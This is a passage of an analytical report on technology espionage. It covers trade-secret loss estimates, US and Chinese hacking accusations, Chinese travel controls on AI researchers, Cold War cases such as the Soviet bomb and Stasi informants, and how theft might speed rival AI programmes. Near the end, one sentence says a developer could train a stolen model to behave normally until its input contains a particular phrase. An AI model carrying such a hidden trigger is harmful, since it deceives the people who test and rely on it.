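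This method gives a larger loss whenever the economy grows, even if nobody has stolen anything more. For an economy of $30 trillion, it would give a loss of $300 billion to $900 billion. The range is a guess about how important trade-secret theft might be, and it cannot show whether theft is rising or how much of it China is responsible for.

Other estimates measure different things. In 2018 the US Trade Representative put the harm from China's technology policies at $50 billion a year or more, but those policies included pressuring foreign companies to share technology as well as hacking. The German industry association Bitkom, which presents its results together with the BfV, estimated damage of €289 billion in 2025. It surveyed about 1,000 companies and scaled their answers up to the whole economy, so a few very large answers can greatly change the total. Its figure also includes sabotage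 and blackmail by ordinary criminals.

Stolen AI research would be hard to value even if investigators knew exactly what was taken. Suppose a developer spends $100 million finding a better training method and a foreign laboratory steals it. The developer may lose no sales if the laboratory has too few chips to use the method, but could lose far more than $100 million if the laboratory releases a free model nearly as good as the developer's. The research budget is therefore a poor measure of the loss, though it is easy to find in the accounts.

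### How figures change as people repeat them

Some figures become less accurate when they are repeated. In 2023 FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if all of those staff worked only on China. The Korea Daily reported this as 50 times the entire American cybersecurity workforce. More than a million Americans work in cybersecurity, so the newspaper's version implies that China has over 50 million hackers.

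A speaker at an April 2026 hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which advises Congress, said that CrowdStrike had reported a 150% rise in espionage attacks from 2024 to 2025. The figure CrowdStrike published was for the rise from 2023 to 2024, and it covered activity by hackers the company links to China. CrowdStrike sells protection against such hackers. It counts what it and its customers detect, so better detection or more customers could explain part of the rise.

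The Korea Daily also cites a European agency's estimate that China has about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. The total includes people in the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Many of them probably watch people inside China, and very few can be looking for AI secrets abroad.

### Why so few cases become public

The small number of court cases is not good evidence that espionage is rare. A company keeps its files when someone copies them, so it may never notice the theft. Google, for example, missed Ding's early uploads for more than a year.

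Companies that do notice may keep quiet for fear of alarming customers and investors, losing business in China or giving other hackers ideas. A trial can also force a company to explain to a jury, and sometimes to the defence's experts, exactly what was secret. Since late 2023 companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose serious cyber incidents, but they decide which incidents are serious, and an employee photographing a document may not count as a cyber incident. OpenAI was not a listed company when it decided not to tell the public or the FBI about its 2023 breach.

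Even if a company reports a theft, prosecutors may decline to bring charges because the suspect has left the country, the evidence of intent is weak or the best evidence is secret. American law lets a judge replace some classified material with a summary, but if the defence needs the original for a fair trial, the government may have to reveal it or drop the charge. An agency may also prefer to watch a spy for years, or to warn the company privately and block the next attempt. The public would probably not hear about any of these cases.

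### From ten cases to hundreds

An invented example shows how much the estimated total number of thefts depends on guesses. Suppose prosecutors have publicly brought ten cases over stolen AI secrets. If companies detect 30% of thefts and report 30% of those they detect, and prosecutors charge 20% of the reported thefts, then the ten cases imply 50 reported thefts, about 167 detected thefts and about 560 thefts in total.

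Now suppose that companies detect 60% of thefts and report half of those, and that prosecutors charge half of the reported ones. The same ten cases then imply only about 67 thefts. One total is more than eight times the other, yet both sets of rates seem plausible, and nobody has reliable data for any of them.

The calculation would be even less certain with real cases. If three of the ten defendants turned out to have stolen nothing, the totals would fall to about 390 and 47. Professional spies are also harder to catch than careless employees, so using one detection rate for everyone would probably undercount the thefts that matter most. The calculation also includes commercial thieves, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the thefts a state ordered.

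### How far to trust the agencies

The agencies have an interest in emphasizing the danger. A frightening threat helps them win money and staff, and the public blames them much more for missing a spy than for a warning that proves exaggerated. They also want companies to be vigilant, so a memorable number may be more useful to them in a speech than a careful one.

Some of the agencies' claims have held up well in court, even though the agencies have an interest in being believed. The evidence at Yanjun Xu's trial matched what they had said for years about Chinese intelligence officers who pose as academics and pay people to give talks. The agencies' descriptions of methods therefore deserve more trust than their totals, especially when they name a victim, a technique and a date that others can check. The 2026 threat assessment also shows that political leaders can have reasons to say less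 about a threat, so the bias is not always towards exaggeration.

The FBI may now have fewer people to look for spies. In *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, published on 6 October, Lucas (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that a shift towards violent crime and immigration had left the bureau's other priorities short of staff. According to Raw Story's summary of the NPR report, *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026), many of the bureau's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60% of their counterintelligence posts, and several had halved the number of squads. The figures came from five anonymous people, who said that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had not ordered the cuts directly, but that managers had moved staff to his priorities and left the old posts empty.

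Earlier in the year, after dismissals that affected one of its counterintelligence units, the FBI had rejected similar concerns, telling CNN that it "maintains a robust counterintelligence operation, with personnel all over the country". The statement did not include the number of filled posts, so it does not contradict the later figures. A week after the NPR report, Essayli said the bureau had entire squads working against Chinese espionage, which could be true even if those squads were at half strength.

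Other evidence makes a shortage plausible. The Intercept (2026) cites government figures from 2025 showing that 2,840 of the FBI's 13,700 special agents, about one in five, were helping with immigration enforcement. The FBI told The Intercept it does not comment on staff numbers. Government Executive (2025) reported that officials expected severe budget cuts at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which combines reports from different agencies to spot campaigns such as Chinese recruitment of scientists. The anonymous sources for both stories may want to protect their colleagues' jobs, but the immigration figures do not depend on them.

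If the shortage is real, the FBI will probably open fewer China cases, and its analysts will take longer to understand the evidence in existing ones. Fewer cases in the next few years would be weak evidence that China is spying less.

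## Chinese accusations of foreign espionage and controls on AI staff

China's government says that foreign spies steal its technology too, and it blames American agencies most often. It has also begun to restrict the travel of some of the people who build China's AI models, partly because it fears they will reveal what they know.

The MSS opened a public account on the messaging app WeChat in 2023 and uses it to warn Chinese citizens about spies. In June 2026 it accused unnamed foreign agencies of paying people to take photographs and measurements at military and technology exhibitions. According to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026), the ministry thinks an analyst could use pictures of circuit boards and chip models to estimate how fast an electronic warfare system works.

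That month the ministry also warned developers about grey-market relay services for foreign AI models, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a relay's operator may be able to read the code and documents that developers send through it.

In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI could help foreign intelligence services collect state data and trade secrets, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported. He also named one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as signs of a jump in hacking ability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen listed political rumour, rather than theft, as the first danger.

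In the best-known chip case, state security officers in Hefei detained a South Korean engineer in December 2023 on suspicion of passing secrets from the memory maker CXMT to South Korea. He had worked at Samsung before joining CXMT, which Korean prosecutors say used Samsung's stolen recipe. His family said he had no access to CXMT's core technology. China's foreign ministry confirmed the arrest, but the authorities did not publish their evidence.

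### Three accusations of hacking

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does aerospace and military research and is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. In September 2022 China's national computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the university's network. They said the intruders had used 41 hacking tools and hidden behind 54 servers in 17 countries.

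According to the investigators, 16 of the tools were identical to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had put online in 2016 and 2017, and another 23 were nearly identical. About 98% of the activity took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and none took place on US weekends. Working hours are as weak a clue here as in Microsoft's 2023 case, and anyone could have used the 16 leaked tools. The 23 near-matches would be better evidence, but outsiders can't judge how similar they are without the files.

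The investigators also said they had identified 13 attackers and had more than 60 contracts connected with the operation. They published neither the names nor the contracts. The NSA has not acknowledged the operation. Dakota Cary, an analyst at the American security company SentinelOne, argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations of this kind lacked the technical data needed to check them and often recycled leaked American documents. The security researcher Lina Lau nevertheless found enough detail in the Chinese reports on the university to reconstruct the alleged attack step by step.

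In December 2024 CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team, accused a suspected American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two technology organisations, an advanced materials design institute and a large energy and digital technology company. The following month, CNCERT reported that the intruders had taken over the institute's software update server and used it to infect more than 270 computers. The malware searched for keywords related to the institute's work and copied about five gigabytes of files.

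The keywords suggest that the intruders knew what they wanted, but don't identify them. CNCERT did not name either victim, so outsiders could not ask them what had happened. Cary's complaint applies here too, since much of the evidence was again about working hours and rented servers. The American government has not acknowledged either intrusion. At the time, it was accusing Chinese hackers of breaking into American telecoms companies, which gave China a reason to publicise its own complaints.

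The MSS made its most detailed accusation in October 2025, when it said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time. According to the MSS, the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 to take data from employees' phones, then used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it allegedly used 42 hacking tools against the centre's internal networks.

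CNCERT published a technical report listing servers and comparing some of the programs with leaked NSA software. The report partly answered Cary's earlier criticism, but researchers abroad still lacked copies of the malware to test the comparison. The NSA said it neither confirms nor denies allegations about its operations, and the American embassy replied that China was the most active cyber threat to the United States. Even if the Chinese account is accurate, it is weak evidence of technology theft, because an attack on a time service could be preparation for wartime sabotage.

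### Huawei in the Snowden documents

Secret NSA documents provide much better evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave them to journalists in 2013. The *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in March 2014 that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in an operation called Shotgiant.

The NSA copied a list of about 1,400 Huawei customers, internal training documents and the source code of some products. It also read Huawei executives' email. It wanted to find out whether the company had links to China's army, and to learn how to break into Huawei equipment that other countries had bought. The published documents do not show what the NSA concluded about those links.

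The White House responded that the United States does not give the intelligence it collects to American companies to make them more competitive. A Huawei executive said that the NSA was doing to his company what Americans had always accused China of doing through it. The documents show that the NSA took a competitor's source code, which is as valuable as many of the secrets in American economic espionage cases, but they do not show that it passed the code to an American company.

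### Spying for the state and spying for companies

American officials distinguish spying for national security, which they regard as normal, from stealing secrets to help companies, which they call illegitimate. President Obama put this distinction in a directive in January 2014. American agencies could collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American businesses a competitive advantage. They could still look for violations of trade rules or sanctions.

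In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed on a similar rule for hacking. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Obama's administration had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking. The promise did not cover theft by employees or hacking for military purposes.

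FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, found that intrusions by groups it linked to China fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. China was reorganising its armed forces, and American prosecutors had just charged the five military officers over the SolarWorld and Alcoa thefts. Some hackers had probably also become harder to detect.

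CrowdStrike said it had seen Chinese attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. That December, when prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the MSS, American officials accused China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. The agreement may have reduced commercial hacking for a year or two, but the evidence is too mixed to separate its effect from that of other factors.

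Beijing has reasons to doubt the distinction between espionage for national security and espionage for commercial gain. The state owns many large Chinese companies, and Xi's definition of national security explicitly includes the economy. The distinction also favors the country whose companies are ahead, because it allows the NSA to copy Huawei's code but forbids a Chinese agency to copy an American competitor's code.

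Some Western critics make similar arguments. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, argued in 2013 that the American complaints were weak because the United States also spies on foreign companies and had proposed a rule that suited its own interests. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, acknowledged in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies because they paid bribes. He said the government complained about the bribes to the foreign officials concerned rather than telling American competitors. An American competitor could still win the contract as a result.

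The distinction is especially hard to apply to AI. An agency that steals a training method to improve its country's weapons can give the method to a private laboratory working under a military contract, and the laboratory can then use it in its next chatbot. Both governments could defend the theft on national security grounds.

### The 2023 counter-espionage law

China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The previous version mainly protected state secrets and intelligence. The new one also covers any documents, data or materials related to national security or national interests, without defining either. It could therefore apply to an AI developer's chip orders or unpublished test results even if no one had marked them secret.

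American officials warned that ordinary business research could become risky. China's foreign ministry replied that foreign companies had nothing to worry about if they obeyed the law.

Article 33 lets the security authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for a certain period if they think the person might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests once abroad. They do not have to show that the person has broken any law. An older exit law gave the government a similar power, so later travel limits on AI researchers may not have needed new legislation.

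### From travel advice to travel approval

The first known limits on AI staff were informal. In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes the advice as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang rather than an official ban. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) says the authorities feared that travellers might reveal China's progress or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. Canadian police had arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request in 2018.

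That March, the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. NDTV's summary says that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports, mostly those of research staff. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, and no one has published how many were affected. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this. A company afraid of losing staff to competitors might hold passports without state instruction.

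By May 2026, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, government agencies required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. State companies already hold senior executives' passports, but such limits are unusual in private ones, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg story. Officials were reportedly choosing people for their importance to the country, not just their rank. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to questions.

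In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese site Newtalk, the rule was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted employee's family. Researchers who travel are less likely to stay abroad if their families are kept at home. The rule may also persuade ambitious engineers to leave China before they become important enough to restrict.

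### Manus

China also uses its power over investment to keep AI technology from leaving. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that can do tasks such as market research and coding by itself. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, the company closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore. This let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

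Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. China soon began an investigation, and its economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The *Financial Times* is the only source for the reported travel ban on two of Manus's co-founders during the investigation.

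By June 2026, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it was independent again.

The Chinese authorities objected to an open purchase, much as the British government did when it stopped the University of Manchester's deal with a Beijing company. The order may not have recovered everything, because Meta had owned Manus for months by then and engineers who had learned how its software worked would still have that knowledge.

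### The rules of 2026

Several regulations now give officials wider written powers. In April the State Council issued rules on supply chain security. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that these let regulators examine foreign companies' commercial conduct as well as foreign governments' measures. A regulation on outbound investment followed on 1 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that it lets the State Council review overseas investments and asset transfers for security risks and order investors to sell their shares, but does not specify which deals would be forbidden. The regulation would probably be useful to officials if another company tried to follow Manus abroad.

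State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September, is the rule that most directly concerns AI staff. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates its main provisions. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has violated rules on exporting technology and may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires them to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of this exception, an AI researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

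The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) write that officials cannot use Article 4 against someone solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the article sets no fixed length for a ban. They advise companies to consider whether even a conversation abroad could count as exporting controlled technology. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders would learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases. By 6 November, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban.

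Order 841 does not account for the travel approvals that Bloomberg described. It applies only where there has been a violation, whereas officials reportedly chose people for their importance. Song and Guan also say it creates no new approval system. The broader exit powers in the older law and in Article 33 might provide a legal basis. But the information that AI staff must ask permission to travel, that this requirement extends to their families, and that passports were collected at DeepSeek comes only from news reports with unnamed sources.

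### How the two sides' evidence compares

| Official claim | Evidence published | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu spied for the MSS (United States, 2021) | Messages, documents and testimony | Defence lawyers, a jury and appeals judges |
| Chinese hackers took Microsoft customers' email (United States, 2024) | A detailed account of the intrusion, but little of the evidence for attribution | Microsoft and the victims, mainly for how it happened |
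| Chinese military intelligence posts false job adverts (Five Eyes, 2026) | A description of the method | Nobody outside the agencies |
| The NSA hacked a Xi'an university (China, 2022) | Tool comparisons, server locations and working hours | Outside researchers, in part |
| An American agency hacked two technology organisations (China, 2024–25) | Server addresses, dates and methods, but no victims' names | Outside researchers, in part |
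| The NSA hacked the time service (China, 2025) | Server addresses and descriptions of the programs | Outside researchers, in part |
| A CXMT engineer spied for South Korea (China, 2024) | None | Nobody outside the Chinese authorities |

China's three hacking reports contain more evidence than the Five Eyes bulletin or most American threat assessments. But their claims have not been tested in a public trial, as the case against Xu was, and neither have many of the American charges against Chinese hackers. China normally tries espionage cases in secret, so outsiders can learn much less from a conviction there.

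Leaks have confirmed some details of state espionage that official statements could not. The Snowden documents showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei, and the i-Soon files showed that MSS offices buy stolen data from contractors. Neither leak included an order to steal a model or a training method from an AI developer.

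## Earlier campaigns of technology espionage and their measured effects

After East Germany and the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers gained access to many of their records, including some on what their spies obtained and what laboratories and factories did with it. These records make it easier to judge whether espionage helped those countries than to judge any current campaign.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

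The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given a Soviet courier a description of that bomb, with a sketch and important dimensions. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also reported on the design, so Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts.

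Earlier, vaguer reports also helped. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, learned from intelligence that a nuclear reactor might produce a new explosive, plutonium. This suggested a way to avoid the very difficult job of separating uranium isotopes, before he had spent much money on either approach.

Soviet scientists still had to repeat most of the work. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the project, suspected that the reports might be disinformation. He let very few scientists see them, so most of the others did their calculations and experiments without knowing that Americans had already done them. Spies also could not supply pure graphite, tonnes of uranium or a working reactor. Kurchatov's team achieved its first chain reaction in December 1946, and its first plutonium-producing reactor started up only in June 1948. The uranium that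 Soviet troops found in Germany in 1945 may have saved about a year, according to a colleague's memory of what Kurchatov told him.

A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet bomb programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. These estimates are plausible because the Soviets successfully tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951. Beria had insisted on testing the American design first because he knew that it worked. That design, which Klaus Fuchs had passed to the Soviets, probably saved less time on its own than his fame suggests, since they would have had to wait for plutonium even with a finished design.

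### Soviet computers and chips

In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over about 4,000 documents on Soviet technology collection. They showed that ministries sent requests for particular machines, designs or documents to the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. The commission combined the requests into a yearly list and divided them among the KGB, military intelligence and civilian bodies such as the trade ministry. In 1980 it issued 3,617 tasks. According to Soviet officials, who had an interest in reporting success, collectors completed 1,085 of them within the year, and the results helped 3,396 research projects.

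The Soviet Union also copied whole families of products. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and at the end of the 1960s Soviet leaders decided to build compatible machines with their Eastern European allies. East German engineers had acquired an IBM 360 and taken it apart by 1970. The first compatible machines appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling its next generation. Soviet factories also copied chips by Texas Instruments, Intel and others.

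The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying American chips guaranteed that the Soviet chip industry would stay behind. Engineers could start copying a chip only once they had a sample, and by the time they had learned to make it, American companies were selling a better one. A CIA study in 1985 found that the Soviets produced good replicas of American processors about five years after the originals appeared. Copying also occupied engineers who might have developed their own designs. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the best Soviet computers of the 1960s, opposed the decision to copy IBM.

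The Soviet Union had good reasons to copy IBM's computers. Its own were often incompatible with one another and had little software, while IBM's customers had already written thousands of programs. Soviet factories struggled with impure materials and poor equipment, and their managers earned more by meeting production targets than by trying something new. These problems would have held back original designs too. Copying probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind, but it is hard to say that it caused the lag.

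Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, later wrote that the CIA used the shopping lists in Vetrov's documents to supply Soviet collectors with faulty technology, including altered chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment.

### East Germany's informants

The most thorough measurement of a state's gains from industrial espionage covers East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

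The estimate relies on a database kept by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. An earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes it. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords for its content. The information came from 2,968 informants, half of whom supplied no more than four items. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344 items.

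To match reports to industries, Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned those they could to 16 industries. Keywords such as "optics" and "polyester fibre" were easy to assign, unlike "object", the most common keyword. A report counted towards an industry if it had at least one of that industry's keywords. This method matched 151,627 reports to industries, about 100,000 of them to computers, electronics and office machines.

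They measured productivity as the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, which economists call total factor productivity. They calculated its growth as follows:

productivity growth = growth in output per worker − ⅓ × growth in capital per worker

For example, if output per worker in a chemical industry grew by 5% and capital per worker by 6%, 2 percentage points of the output growth would be attributed to the extra capital and 3 to higher productivity.

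They then compared the number of reports an industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East over the next three years. They accounted for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries at once, the size of the existing gap, and patent applications, which roughly measure each country's own research. In the draft, an extra 1.4 reports per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data, narrowed the gap by about 7%.

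Most of the Stasi's reports seem to have been useless. From 1980 its evaluators graded many of them and gave only 2.8% of those the top mark. Glitz and Meyersson found that the top-graded reports had by far the largest effect, and they detected no effect from the middling ones, which made up the great majority. Reports with low marks also appeared to help, so the exact estimates for each grade are not very reliable.

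Espionage also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because its engineers there could understand and use what they received. In electronics, the main target, it only slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany. West German productivity in the sector rose from less than 5 times East German productivity in 1972 to about 5 times in 1989. The draft estimates that without spying it would have been more than 6 times as high.

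### Did the spying cause the gains?

The main difficulty is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. East German microcomputer production rose as more reports about microcomputers arrived, but the government might have ordered both more computers and more spying on computer makers. The extra investment, which patents only partly capture, could then explain much of the improvement.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this problem with two tests. One used only the pattern of reports from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to a different industry when its priorities changed. The other used cases where a productive informant stopped reporting, perhaps because of retirement or a new job. Both tests produced larger estimates than the main method. They also checked whether Stasi reports predicted changes in 18 other countries' productivity relative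 to West Germany's and found no similar effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects trends in West German industry.

These tests make a real effect likely, but its size remains uncertain. The Stasi may have placed the informants it had in 1970 in industries that the government already planned to expand. It also smuggled embargoed machines, which could have raised productivity in the same industries that its informants reported on. The comparison covers only 16 industries, and East German output is hard to value because planners set the prices. The published estimate of the benefit is also more than double the one in the 2017 draft, which was about 6%.

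Even the published figure is small compared with the productivity gap between West and East German industry. According to the draft, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive in 1989, and applying the 13.3% would raise that ratio to about 3.3.

The historian Kristie Macrakis reached a much gloomier conclusion from the Stasi's files, arguing that its technology espionage ultimately failed because science needs openness, and that East Germany spent more and more on stealing technology instead of developing it. In 1986, the state optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and it received material from several informants. The company presented a prototype in 1988, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce the chip. Glitz and Meyersson found some support for her view, since East German industries that received more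 reports later applied for fewer patents. Both accounts can be right, because the stolen information may have raised output for a time while making the country more dependent on it.

### What victims lose

Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026) studied 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American companies. China was the beneficiary in about 80% of them. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies where attempted thefts failed had no such decline, which suggests that the successful thefts caused the losses. The average may overstate the harm from a typical theft, because companies and prosecutors are more likely to pursue serious ones.

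Espionage can hurt the victim without benefiting the thief. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of the world market as a result. Chinese exports also rose in industries where the espionage had failed, so the effect of the successful thefts is hard to isolate. East Germany's benefit from spying is easier to see than the harm to West Germany. The spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, and the two countries' companies hardly competed with each other.

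### Why stealth fighters are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying weapons has become much harder over the past century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-35, an American stealth fighter, has 5.6 million lines of software code. The more parts there are, the more ways they can interfere with one another, and a copier who does not know why the designers made a particular choice may not be able to fix the resulting problems.

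The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up with a rival's military technology. Britain launched a new kind of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite starting late and making poor use of its intelligence. China had far more money and foreign information than Germany when it tried to match the F-22, America's first stealth fighter built for air combat. Hackers from China had broken into American networks in 2007, 2009 and 2011, according to a passage from the Gillis' article quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). China denies stealing such designs. The Gillis judged that China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, was still inferior to the F-22 after twenty years of work. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point to engines and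 aerospace software as particular weaknesses.

Some of the knowledge needed to copy a technology is not written down. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. A thief may also lack the necessary machines. A spy ring in the US Navy told the Soviet Union how to make quieter submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. This obstacle was less permanent than the Gillis' account suggests, because the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from a Japanese company in the early 1980s.

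The article started a debate in the same journal, where *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) discussed how easily rising powers can imitate weapons. One weakness of the argument is its standard of success, because an inferior copy may still have arrived years earlier and cost much less than it would have without espionage. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, says this happened with the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*, which agrees that the aircraft is not equal to the F-22.

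Foreign technology can also become more useful as a country's own industry improves. Years before the Gillis' article, the analyst James Lewis told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* that Chinese weapons had improved through a combination of better manufacturing and foreign technology. He said China's own research was not yet good enough to build modern weapons, except in a few fields such as missiles. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, a 2025 opinion piece, asserts that China has caught up with the West or overtaken it. If so, the Gillis were too confident about how long the American lead would last, but not necessarily wrong about copying, because China could have caught up mainly through its own research.

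### When theft helped, and whether AI is similar

Stolen information helped most when its recipients could nearly do the work themselves. Kurchatov had excellent physicists, and East Germany gained most in industries whose technology was close to the West's. AI laboratories that already train large models are in a similar position. Their researchers could quickly understand a rival's unpublished method and test it on a small model within days.

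A few good pieces of information were worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. The early hint about plutonium that Kurchatov received is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI training method that can be described in one sentence. With either, researchers know which of several expensive approaches to try. A record of failed experiments could be just as useful.

The Gillis' argument applies much less well to a finished model. A copied aircraft part may be a tenth of a millimetre out, but copied weights are identical to the original and behave the same way on suitable chips. Someone can run the model without understanding how its developers made it. Software was one of the hardest parts of a stealth fighter to imitate, largely because it had to work with that particular aircraft, whereas a language model does not have to be matched to a particular machine.

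Data centres are more like the Soviet reactors, because a thief who has the plans still needs the chips and the electricity. Training the next model also takes people who can tell why a run on thousands of chips has gone wrong, and much of that skill comes from experience. A thief could hire some of these people, but each may know only a small part of the system.

Theft is worth more when the technology changes slowly. The bomb design of 1945 was still valuable in 1949, whereas the IBM 360 was out of date before the Soviet copies appeared. Kao and Tadepalli found that victims lost most revenue in industries with relatively low research spending, where an established technology stays valuable for longer. The pace of change in AI is much closer to that in computing. But copying a model takes hours or days rather than years, so a state with lasting access to a developer's network could stay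 only slightly behind.

A stolen model is also easier to test than a bomb or a turbine, because the thief can give it problems and see at once how well it solves them. Sabotage of the kind Weiss described would be harder to find, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase. A cautious government might therefore hesitate to use a stolen model in its weapons or intelligence systems, even if it passed every test.

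## Whether espionage has sped up rival AI programmes

Researchers could measure what East Germany gained from its spies because they had the Stasi's files. Nobody outside China's AI laboratories has comparable records, so researchers have to ask how far behind Chinese developers would be today if they had never received stolen material. The question matters mainly for China, because Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developers close to the leading ones.

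Without theft, rival AI programmes would be behind by today's gap plus the time that theft has saved them. Several groups have measured the gap, but nobody has measured the time saved, which depends on what a laboratory would have done without the stolen information.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The newest figure comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, which anyone can download, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so it depends partly on when companies choose to publish.

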